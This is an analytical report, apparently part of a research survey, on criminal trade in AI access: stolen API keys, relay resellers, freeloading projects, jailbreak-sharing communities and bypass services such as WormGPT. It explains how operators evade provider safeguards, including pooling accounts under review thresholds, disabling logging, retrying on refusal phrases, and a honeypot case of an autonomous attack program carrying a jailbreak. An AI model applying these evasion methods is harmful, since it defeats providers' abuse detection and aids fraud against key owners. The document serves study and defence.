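A provider can stop a bypass service without understanding its jailbreak by closing the account that sends the requests. The operator can copy the jailbreak for free because it is only text, but an account is harder to replace because it usually comes with a payment method, a history and a named owner. Since the provider can close an account overnight, an operator who wants to stay in business needs accounts that are cheap enough to keep replacing.

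The sooner a provider closes an operator's accounts, the cheaper those accounts must be. Suppose an operator pays $5 for an account. Replacing it adds one cent to the cost of each message if the provider closes it after 500 messages, but 25 cents if the provider closes it after 20. Kriminal charged between five and ten cents a message, so a service with its prices could afford to lose an account every 500 messages but not every 20. The operator must also pay for the tokens, unless someone else is billed for them.

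*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports findings from the security company Symantec. Its researchers explained that attackers who use a stolen key or a stranger's server stay anonymous, avoid the bans a provider would impose for abuse, and leave the victim to pay.

A request sent with a stolen key goes through the same trained refusals and classifiers as a request from the key's owner, so a bypass service still needs a jailbreak. But a stolen key may come with a looser content filter than a new account would have, because Azure customers can adjust the filter's thresholds. The provider's reviewers may also be slower to suspect an account if it belongs to a company with a long record of ordinary use.

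### LLMjacking since 2024

The cloud security company Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) follows up on attacks the company first described in May of that year. Sysdig's researchers coined "LLMjacking" for using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. The name echoes cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

The attackers that Sysdig monitored used models on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude. They usually sent a few hundred requests a day, but on July 11, 2024 they sent 61,000 in three hours. Sysdig had earlier estimated that an attacker using Claude 2 could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day, and that one using the newer Claude 3 Opus could cost two to three times as much.

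At first, the attackers used models the victim had already turned on, and some avoided accounts that logged prompts. By September 2024, Sysdig had seen attackers try to turn on more models and disable the logging.

About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig could read involved role play, most of it sexual, and few had anything to do with hacking. One user appeared to be a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a degree project, a chatbot that would show students their timetables and marks. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia, and Sysdig believes the student used a bot hosted abroad that forwarded the prompts using stolen credentials. Sysdig could read prompts only when the attackers had not checked for logging, so the sample leaves out more careful attackers, who may have had more to hide.

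One attacker had a model write a program that sent requests continuously, checked the answers for common refusal phrases and tried again when it found one. With stolen access, the victim pays for every failed attempt, so even a jailbreak that works once in 50 tries can be worth using.

Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, describes how these attacks became a trade. Attackers placed several stolen accounts behind one server, which gave customers a single point of access and hid the credentials from them. They also kept up with new releases, targeting DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, within days of its launch. According to Morin, by early 2026 criminals were selling stolen access on a commercial scale, so buyers no longer needed any technical skill.

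Thieves can also collect keys in bulk by attacking companies that hold them for many customers. In March 2026, a criminal group claimed to have compromised a widely used program that connects businesses to several AI providers. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that this could expose many AI keys. Read and McCarthy (2026) reported in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, published by the cloud security company Wiz, that at least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed security incidents in October. By November 3, they had added three more. They attributed the attacks to AI agents and wrote that the series had been leading to LLMjacking at scale. Criminals did not necessarily obtain usable keys from all twelve platforms.

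### Half a million requests in eight hours

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2, 2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) lists victims in finance, retail, technology and transport across North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents. At some companies the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

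*Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"; Antipov, 2026) reports that, in the main case, an attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Google estimated that a resale service had cost the victim nearly $1 million in tokens. The service sold what it called unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month.

The attacker averaged at least 17 requests a second during the eight hours. If those requests account for the whole bill, each one cost the victim about $2.

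An average of $2 is high for one request. At an example price of $5 per million tokens, it would buy 400,000 tokens, or roughly 300,000 words. A program working through a large body of code might send that much at once, but an ordinary chat message is far smaller. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has written that relays can generate tens of millions of requests a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, which comes to at most ten cents a request. The bill in Google's case may therefore include requests from outside those eight hours, which would bring the average below $2.

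The subscription price makes little sense if the seller pays for the tokens. A $60 monthly subscription covers only 30 requests at $2 each, or 600 at ten cents each. The victim's bill equaled about 16,000 monthly subscriptions. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) notes that Google believes the service runs on stolen keys.

Muncaster reports that Google has also noticed a division of labour. Some criminals specialise in breaking into accounts, while others run relays, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", that combine and resell the access. Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers added stolen credentials to a relay within minutes, leading to nearly $1 million in charges before the victim discovered and contained the theft.

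Bills can grow this large partly because of how providers charge. Unit 42 explains that many providers do not cap an account's token use, so that customers' work does not stop unexpectedly. It says they add up the charges at the end of a billing period. A victim may not notice the theft until then, and has little chance of getting the money back.

The software developer Simon Willison wants providers to offer strict spending caps. He writes in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) that he would rather have his own AI applications stop working than exceed a limit he had set. A bill of $1 million in eight hours averages about $35 a second, so a $1,000 cap would stop it in about half a minute. But the cap would also shut down the victim's own AI products, and an attacker with enough control over the account could remove it.

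Some thieves do have that much control, and cancelling the stolen key would not end their break-ins. Antipov describes another group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, that got into a company's cloud account and tried to create more keys. The company's bill quickly passed $100,000. In other attacks, the intruders searched databases for passwords and set up hidden accounts so that they could return.

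A huge bill is also bad for the reseller, because it alerts the victim. A reseller with keys from many victims can avoid this by using each key lightly. Half a million requests are obvious on one company's account, but spread evenly across a thousand companies they come to 500 each, which might pass for normal growth.

### What decoy servers recorded

The AI security company Pillar Security set up a honeypot, a decoy system that records what attackers try to do to it. The honeypot imitated a poorly protected AI server. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026, but its stated average of 972 sessions a day fits 36 days better than 40.

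Researchers linked some of this activity to an online marketplace that sold discounted access to more than 30 AI providers without permission. The seller advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. Computers connected to the marketplace tested servers it might use, checking which models they offered and how good the answers were. On average, these tests came two to eight hours after public scans of the internet, so a company that leaves a server unprotected may have less than a day to secure it.

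Cohen and Fogel call this the first LLMjacking marketplace that researchers have traced from the search for targets to the resale of access. But the 35,000 sessions do not measure the marketplace's size, because by late January 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' files and databases. The researchers found no confirmed connection between that campaign and the marketplace.

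The honeypot also imitated a different target from the one in Google's main case. Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers, and someone who takes over such a server gets free computing power but not necessarily access to Claude or GPT. Commercial providers cannot see requests sent to those open-weight models. But if the server forwards requests to a commercial model through the company's paid accounts, the provider receives the attacker's requests under the company's name.

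In 2026, a Symantec honeypot posing as an unprotected AI service received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for usable models or exposed settings files, or attempts to use stolen keys. One group sent the complete instructions for an attack program, apparently believing that a real model would carry them out. The program was supposed to use the victim's model to find new targets, break into them and install cryptocurrency miners, running for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

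Markovic reports that those instructions included a jailbreak, in case the model behind the server was a commercial one. The operators were looking for access that someone else would pay for, and they had brought their own means of overcoming refusals. Symantec's decoy did not carry out the instructions, so the experiment does not show whether the jailbreak would have worked.

### A tool that runs on its buyers' keys

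A seller can also leave customers to supply their own access to the models. The security company Bitsight found an automated hacking tool of this kind on a restricted criminal forum (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and lists targets. The tool then uses the models to look for weaknesses in those targets, and the owners of the keys pay for the usage.

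Having buyers supply their own keys protects the seller, who runs no model and needs no account with a provider. If Anthropic cancels one buyer's stolen key, that buyer has to find another, but the seller and the other customers are unaffected. Keanu's bot and Kriminal were easier to disrupt because all their users depended on access that the operator had arranged.

A stolen key alone cannot get around the provider's safety training. For the arrangement to do that, as Pogorelec writes it does, the tool would also have to word its requests so that the model accepts them. Trim's scanner may do this.

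The seller claimed the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 computers. Bitsight could not verify the claim, but argued that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were real. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically for running scanners like it.

Such tools give hackers a direct use for stolen keys, but much of the demand comes from people who want cheap AI for ordinary work. Some sellers, including the group Microsoft calls Storm-2139, combine stolen keys with a way around the filter. However, most published figures on stolen access cover only requests and dollars, without separating prohibited uses from harmless ones.

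### The relay market

A relay is a server that forwards requests from many customers to a provider, using accounts the customers do not own. A customer buys credit from the relay's operator and receives a key that works only on the relay. When the customer's program sends a request, the relay checks the credit, chooses one of the operator's accounts and forwards the request with that account's key. It then returns the answer and deducts the price from the customer's credit. As with a legitimate gateway, the provider sees the operator's accounts and not the customer.

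Unit 42 found that many relays run on a few open-source programs, which handle billing, choose between models and switch between accounts. Willison describes the main ones as legitimate products that businesses can use to spread their own requests over several keys. Finding such a program on a server therefore does not prove that its operator is reselling stolen access.

Matt Lenhard, whose investigation Willison summarised, found that the discount trade operates mostly in China. Its customers want cheap tokens or a way around regional restrictions, and some collect the answers to train their own models. Unit 42 likewise found that many customers are developers looking for cheap access. It saw many of the advertisements on Chinese-language shopping sites such as Taobao, where buyers can pay anonymously.

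Most relay customers do not need a jailbreak. A programmer in a country that Anthropic or OpenAI does not serve may want the same coding help as a programmer in Paris. The relay may break the provider's rules on resale and location, but the requests it forwards can be acceptable. It may also send them to a cheaper model than the customer paid for.

Lenhard's investigation found that relay operators get their discounts by abusing free trials, sending requests through other companies' unprotected customer-service chatbots, and paying with stolen credit cards or reversing the payments afterwards. Some of these methods cost the provider money and others cost a third party. Unit 42 emphasizes stolen credentials more, arguing that an operator who bought tokens at full price could not profit by reselling them at a discount.

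Neither account shows how much of the supply comes from theft. Willison notes that Lenhard relied mainly on a thread in one Chinese-language forum. Unit 42 investigates break-ins for the affected companies, so it probably encounters relays that use stolen keys more often than relays that use free trials.

A low price doesn't prove theft either. Pogorelec reports that Bitsight found a reseller offering GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, at 5.3 cents per million input tokens, about 95% below the official API's price of $1.12. But the reseller might have been running its own downloaded copy on cheap hardware. A discount that large would be much more suspicious for a closed model such as Claude, which a reseller cannot legally download and run.

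State-linked hackers use relays too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes UNC5673, a China-linked group that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. The group used publicly available software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, which let its members share the accounts and their cost. Another China-linked group, UNC6201, tried to use a public program that was supposed to register premium accounts automatically and cancel them immediately.

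Google concluded that such methods give hackers large-scale access to high-quality AI while protecting their operations from account bans. Even a group that can afford a subscription has reason to use them, because a single account in its own name would let the provider see everything it asked. If the group has a steady supply of new accounts, a ban does little to interrupt its work, and the provider sees only part of that work in the banned account.

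Google Threat Intelligence Group also found programs that disguise automated browsers as ordinary users, and control panels that could manage hundreds of accounts at once. Many of these programs are free to download and have legitimate uses, so an operator can build most of a relay from existing parts. Kriminal's operators similarly built their service from rented parts.

### Repackaged free access

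Many AI products offer limited free use. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied software that turns this free use into an API. They counted a project only if it got free access through a product's website or app, offered its own API, and used that free access to answer the requests it received. For example, someone could use such a project to run a coding assistant on the free version of a chatbot. In one case they cite, developers had turned a restaurant chain's customer-service chatbot into a backend for programming tools.

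The researchers began with 100 possible projects and accepted 76. To test how clear their rules were, two of them judged 70 of the projects separately. Their agreement scored 0.919, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for more projects, using the features of the accepted ones, and ended with 513.

Each project could offer several routes to a model, and Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 of these routes to 64 AI services. On 304 of them (19.1%), the software could choose between accounts or rotate through them, so it could continue on another account if one reached its limit. Each request might look valid to the provider, even though the user's total went well beyond the free allowance.

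Developers created 93.0% of the projects in 2026. This suggests rapid growth but may exaggerate it, since a project can stop working when a provider changes its product, and older ones may have disappeared from GitHub before the study. The ten most popular projects had 89.0% of all the "stars" that GitHub users give to projects they like. Stars do not measure how many people run the software, but they suggest that a few projects matter far more than the rest.

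Just over half of the projects (264) used the free web version of at least one of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. Better protection at those four services could disrupt many of these projects, although those with other means of access could keep working.

The researchers found terms of use for 62 of the 64 services, and 58 of those explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices they examined. The table includes both outright bans and conditional restrictions.

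| Practice | Services that restrict it | Share of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated access | 57 | 91.9% |
| Redistributing access | 50 | 80.6% |
| Getting around usage limits | 49 | 79.0% |
| Sharing accounts | 48 | 77.4% |
| Using several accounts or repeatedly claiming free allowances | 35 | 56.5% |

The practice closest to account pooling, using several accounts, was the one that the fewest services restricted. Some of the 27 services that did not restrict it may still be able to act against it under their rules on usage limits or account sharing. But a rule has little effect on an operator who expects to lose accounts, unless the provider can tell which accounts the same operator controls.

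Hou and colleagues did not study bypass services specifically. They excluded routes that relied only on paid subscriptions, developer APIs or models on the user's own computer. They also excluded abuse that consisted only of asking for prohibited content. Their count therefore does not estimate how many people use these projects to get around a filter. It does show that software for sharing and rotating accounts is easy to find, so an operator who wants prohibited output does not have to write new software.

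### What pooling does to detection

Account pooling means spreading requests over many accounts or keys so that no single one shows the whole pattern. It gets around any rule that is applied to each account separately.

A provider might review an account once its classifiers have flagged 10 of the account's requests in a month. If a bypass service sends 300 requests that the classifiers flag from one account that month, a reviewer will soon look at it. If the operator spreads them evenly over 100 accounts, the classifiers still flag all 300, but each account has only three flagged requests, and none comes up for review unless the provider links the accounts.

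The operator does not even need 100 accounts, as the table shows.

| Accounts | Flagged requests per account | Accounts reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 34 | 8 or 9 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 |

With 34 accounts, the operator would have to know the threshold and divide the requests carefully. With 100, the software could choose an account at random for each request, and there would still be only about a 10% chance that any account reached 10 flagged requests.

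Lowering the threshold would catch more of the operator's accounts, but it would also catch honest customers who set off classifiers by mistake. Suppose the provider has a million honest accounts and each triggers a false alarm once every two months on average. If these false alarms happen independently, almost no honest account will reach a threshold of 10 in a month. With a threshold of three, all 100 of the operator's accounts come up for review, but so do about 14,400 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the accounts under review belong to the operator.

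Measuring the share of requests that the classifiers flag, instead of the number, would avoid some of these mistakes. A service that exists only to produce prohibited output might have 300 of its 600 requests flagged, or 50%, and spreading them over more accounts would not change that proportion. But an operator who buys access from a general relay mixes those requests with traffic from other customers, such as programmers who came for a discount. If the relay sends 30,000 requests in total, the same 300 are only 1% of them, which makes the bypass service harder to detect.

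Stolen keys similarly hide an operator's requests, because the victim's employees are still using the account. Closing an account registered with false details hurts only the operator's business, but closing a hospital's or bank's account can interrupt work that people depend on. The provider therefore has good reason to contact such a customer before acting, and the thief can keep sending requests in the meantime.

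OpenAI's warnings are meant for honest developers, who usually get seven days to find the user responsible. But an operator with a pool of accounts can use that time to move its customers to another account and abandon the first, and the customers may never notice the change.

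## How jailbreaks and bypass services spread

An operator with access to a model still needs a jailbreak and customers. People have published jailbreaks, usually for free, since shortly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Sellers advertise in many of the forums and chat groups where these jailbreaks circulate.

### From a shared prompt to a product

Shen, Chen and colleagues studied the first year of this sharing in *Do Anything Now* (2023). They collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (group chats), three websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, based mainly on the labels users had given them.

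| Where people shared the prompts | Jailbreaks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 509 | 36.2% |
| Discord | 469 | 33.4% |
| Reddit | 425 | 30.2% |
| Public datasets | 2 | 0.1% |

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

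Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording to see how people copied and changed them. About 91% of the 131 groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small groups, and 42 days passed between the first posting and the last. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people keep copying and revising a prompt that works, while the others soon disappear. However, the figures measure how long people shared versions of a prompt, which may be longer than any one version worked.

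Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues attribute this to sites where users could combine a jailbreak with a model and publish the result as a chatbot. Visitors to these sites, like users of a bypass service, could use the jailbreak without copying a prompt.

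Iyer (2024), in *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models*, summarises Indiana University research that examined 212 malicious AI services, starting from 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums. Some operators had also put their services on ordinary chatbot-hosting platforms, where they could reach people who would never visit a criminal forum.

Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post one group of jailbreak prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Those prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Publishing a jailbreak can earn its finder a reputation, as Trim hoped to do with a free tutorial before offering a product, but it also shows the provider what to fix.

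By 2026 the trade had many more outlets. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes jailbreak activity on forums, in Telegram channels and direct messages, and on GitHub, which also hosts much of the software for sharing accounts. The security company ReliaQuest found people selling jailbreaks alongside discounted AI accounts and subscriptions to "dark" models, and sharing lists of uncensored models. A buyer no longer needs to know anyone in these circles. For *WormGPT* (2026), researchers at the security company SOCRadar bought a service from a public website, paid in cryptocurrency, and had access through a Telegram bot within an hour.

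Many of the jailbreaks in circulation work poorly. *PrompTrend* (2025) traced 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked to Discord, more than to any other platform. In its tests, prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub 1.3%. Sellers can therefore charge for finding the ones that work, even if every jailbreak in the product is available for free.

### Hobbyists and role-players

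Reddit's main forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it on December 18, 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Most of its members may not have been criminals. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of chatbot users in which 121 people said they had jailbroken a chatbot for entertainment, 129 to explore its abilities and limits, and 120 to get specific information. People who said they knew more about chatbots were more likely to have jailbroken one.

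Role-players are another large group. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined 5.76 million chatbots on a platform where users create characters to talk to. In the online communities the researchers studied, people mainly wanted romantic or sexual role play and interactive stories, and many of the characters they created involved unequal power or explicit violence. The study was not about jailbreaks, but providers often filter sexual and violent text, which gives some of these users a reason to look for jailbreaks. Most of the stolen access that Sysdig could observe in 2024 was also used for role play.

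A jailbreak written for fiction can still help a criminal. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the 11 larger groups on 13 kinds of prohibited question, regardless of the prompts' original purpose. The prompts raised the share of malware questions that an early version of GPT-3.5 answered from 9% to 64%. Some prompts were too specialised to be useful for other purposes. One gave the model an erotic character, and the model then declined to write political campaign emails because they did not suit the role, although it wrote them without the jailbreak.

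This overlap also makes jailbreaks harder to detect. The researchers found that most were close in meaning to ordinary role-play prompts, so software that looks for role play would also flag many harmless games and stories.

People advertise to both groups on criminal forums. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched 16,106 listings on three forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted finished applications, for uses including erotic role play and malicious code. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one. The researchers searched for models they already knew by name, so they would have missed sellers who hid the model's name.

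### What counts of forum posts can show

Bitsight tracked thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Pogorelec reports how often several subjects came up compared with the start of the period.

| Subject | Change in mentions |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Up about 75% |
| AI agents and related techniques | Up 67% |
| AI overall | Up 45% |
| Phishing | Down 8.5% |
| Branded criminal chatbots, such as WormGPT | Down 8.7% |
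| Ransomware | Down 49% |

Jailbreaking was the biggest AI topic. If the overall AI figure includes both jailbreaking and branded chatbots, jailbreaking's share of the AI discussion grew by about a fifth, while the chatbots' share fell by more than a third. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek, which people can run outside any provider's control, also rose sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked these models by how readily they complied with requests, and some members modified the models to remove refusals.

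The three-quarters growth in jailbreak talk does not measure growth in jailbreaking itself, because a post may be an advertisement, a question, a complaint or a link to a news story. If jailbreaks stop working sooner, forum members have to ask for new ones more often, so talk could increase while successful use declines. Talk can also fall while successful use rises. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found that discussion of writing web articles with AI peaked early and then fell steadily, and argues that this may be because the methods had started to work well.

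Hughes and colleagues both counted and read posts from a University of Cambridge archive of cybercrime forums. Their sample contained 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and they later extended it to July 2026. Discussion of criminal chatbots had declined since early 2024, mostly replaced by discussion of jailbreaking mainstream models. Even before that, most people discussing these chatbots were asking for free access, speculating about the future or reporting that the code was unusable without expert help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with one, and believe that much of the talk was a shared hobby.

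The researchers acknowledge that skilled users may keep quiet and that their archive leaves out invitation-only groups. Still, they argue that if the tools worked well, people would be selling add-ons and guides for them on the open forums. That is a reasonable inference about beginners, who use those forums to learn, but a weaker one about established criminals, who have less need to buy or sell there.

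Other companies' totals are difficult to reconcile with these. The intelligence company Flashpoint found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, is based on about 7,400 posts about AI. It says the use of AI in attacks came up only sporadically on underground platforms before 2025, but Hughes and colleagues found that sellers had advertised criminal chatbots on most major forums until late 2024. These differences probably reflect which forums each team watched and which words it searched for more than any change in crime. A trend within one fixed set of forums, like Bitsight's, is more informative than a total, though it can still change when members move elsewhere. Bitsight's researchers think takedowns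 and moves to closed channels explain part of the fall in ransomware talk.

### Why the WormGPT name survives

The first WormGPT ran from June 28 to August 8, 2023. More than a hundred media outlets covered it, according to SOCRadar, and the attention helped drive its creator to close it. The day after it closed, a seller on the same forums advertised a $10 product called Evil-GPT as the best alternative. By 2024 somebody was advertising "WormGPT 3.0", and the Grok and Mixtral bots that Simonovich tested came later. Two public websites also offered subscriptions under the name, with no verifiable connection to the original developer. Many of the uncensored models on criminal forums are now sold as WormGPT, according to The Record.

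The WormGPT name survives because anyone can use it and it is already famous. To sue an imitator, WormGPT's creator would have to go to court as the owner of a criminal product. Buyers usually cannot test a service before paying, so a name they have read about in the news may reassure them, even though they learn nothing about the seller from it. A seller can also use a well-known name without having a product. When Cisco Talos tried to get access to FraudGPT, another brand from 2023, the seller supplied a login that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for software to get past the login page.

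On February 10, 2026, someone posted what they said was the user database of one of the WormGPT websites, with records of more than 19,000 users, including email addresses, payment information and subscription details. Zimmermann reports in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* that the operators had not confirmed the breach, but that the sample looked consistent with real user records.

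If the database is genuine, many people are willing to register with a site that offers criminal AI and to give an anonymous operator details that could identify them. The first WormGPT had about 200 paying customers by its developer's account, so the name may have reached far more people after its creator gave it up, although the 19,000 figure is a count of users, some of whom may never have paid. The email addresses also don't show why people signed up. Some were probably curious, and security researchers buy these services too, as SOCRadar did.

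### How a provider's fix spreads

A provider can stop a jailbreak for everyone who uses a model by changing the model or its filters. Shen and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5. Prompts from the larger groups succeeded 67% of the time on the June 2023 version, but 10% of the time on the version released that November. The new version refused even to do simple arithmetic when those prompts were attached. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks, whatever the question.

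That made the fix vulnerable to rewording. Small changes to the text raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, and it usually took fewer than ten attempts to beat the original rate. The fix also missed some less popular jailbreaks. Three from the smaller groups, including two from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time.

When a provider blocks a jailbreak, users notice refusals and complain, and somebody may post a revised version, but the old copies stay online. Stevens found a forum post still offering a ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023. In threads that Hughes and colleagues read, forum members said that since late 2024 new jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots had become harder to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many turned to sharing jailbreaks for downloaded models, which no provider can update, although those models were generally slower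 and less capable.

Researchers disagree about whether attackers are keeping up. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities dedicated to jailbreaking, while the models' answers had become less toxic. It argues that human ingenuity has reached a limit, and that academic papers may now be the only source of truly new and complex jailbreaks, which makes publishing them riskier. But Hughes and colleagues saw jailbreaks become more elaborate in 2026, and Stevens describes users building repeatable processes that test several models and retry automatically. A study of conversations could miss this progress, because each message may stay simple while the software that sends it improves.

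Nobody has published a measurement of how long sellers take to recover from a fix. Keanu's bot had a new system prompt within days after Simonovich extracted the first one, but Simonovich did not establish that xAI had blocked anything. Evil-GPT appeared a day after WormGPT closed, but this is evidence only of how quickly a seller can advertise a new tool.

How long a jailbreak lasts matters because customers pay by the month. If a jailbreak lasts seven days and the operator needs one more to replace it, the service is down about four days a month. If the jailbreak lasts only three days, the service is down more than seven. An operator can reduce these gaps by keeping a spare jailbreak or switching to another model, but both take work. Short-lived jailbreaks also make free prompts less reliable, which gives people who cannot write their own another reason to subscribe.

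## What buyers of bypass services receive

Someone who pays for a jailbroken Claude may get a cheaper model, a model that still refuses, or a model that complies but gives bad answers. A service can have one of these problems without the others. Keanu's bot, for example, had a misleading name but still produced the phishing email and password-stealing script that Simonovich asked for.

Some buyers get nothing. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams on cybercrime forums in 2026, mostly by sellers who pretended to resell access to Claude.

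### Services on sale in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an Indiana University study of 212 malicious AI services, only 14 of which were commercial. The researchers searched underground listings from November 2022 to October 2023 for 145 keywords, then used GPT-4 and their own reading to narrow the results to 25 advertisements for those 14 services.

The other 198 were chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary platforms where people can publish a chatbot with their own instructions. Keyword searches there produced 749 candidates, and a classifier marked 571 of them as suspicious. The researchers then sent these chatbots malicious requests and kept only those that gave at least one well-formed malicious answer. The sample therefore cannot show how many supposedly malicious chatbots fail to produce such answers.

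Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 commercial services, two for free and seven by paying. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took their money but never gave them access. Another seller became suspicious and refused to sell. Two cryptocurrency addresses used by the WormGPT seller received $28,325 in under two months, though this doesn't show that the buyers received a working product.

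The services and chatbots used eight backend models:

- four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003)
- two from Anthropic (Claude-instant and Claude-2-100k)
- two uncensored open-weight models (Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored)

Of the 198 free chatbots, 174 ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers identified most of the underlying models from source code, network traffic or the platforms' own pages. For three services, they also trained software to recognise each model's style of answer. They collected 182 jailbreak prompts, including 52 that they got chatbots to reveal. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT needed no jailbreak because they ran on old Davinci models, which already answered malicious requests.

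The researchers tested each service with 31 requests from the sellers' advertisements: 21 for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. They sent each request three times. An answer first had to be in the right form, such as code when the request was for code. Code then had to compile, websites had to open in a browser, and emails had to be easy to read. Finally, the answer had to get past antivirus scanners or a spam filter. The table shows the share of all answers that passed every check.

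| Service | Price | Backend model | Code | Emails | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not reported | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 13% | 0% |
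| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not reported | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and quality. Three services that used GPT-3.5 had code scores ranging from 5% to 67%, so the backend model did not determine quality either. The jailbreak and the rest of the wrapper probably account for much of that difference.

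The services also failed at different stages. XXXGPT returned code for only 14% of the coding requests, so its main problem was getting the model to answer. FreedomGPT's uncensored model returned code for 90% of them, but only 21% of its answers compiled. A seller could truthfully advertise that FreedomGPT answers almost any request, but most of the code buyers received would not compile.

Customer reviews were more informative than prices. Four services had consistently positive reviews on the forums, and three of them (Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT) were among the four best at writing code. The other was FreedomGPT.

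Passing every check did not prove that an answer would work in an attack. Two security professionals read 30 of the programs that had passed and found that four were harmless. The researchers also asked the services for programs to exploit two publicly known software flaws. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of those 22 only printed a description of the flaw. Some of the services' programs did work against software made deliberately insecure for security training, so the models could produce the general type of attack but could not adapt it to a real target.

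These results cover models from 2023 and earlier. OpenAI retired the Davinci models in January 2024, which ended WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT. By March, the websites for EscapeGPT and BadGPT had also closed. The four services that were best at writing code were all gone within months of the test, and none of the remaining services had scored above 22%.

Hughes and colleagues also caution that models, tools and safeguards have changed considerably since then. Kriminal and Trim's product use far stronger models than GPT-3.5, so a working service can probably do more today than the old failure rates indicate. Newer research has mostly tested resellers and jailbreaks separately.

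### Whether resellers supply the promised model

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial APIs, which resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. They found 17 such services in code connected with 187 academic papers, which means many of the customers were researchers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

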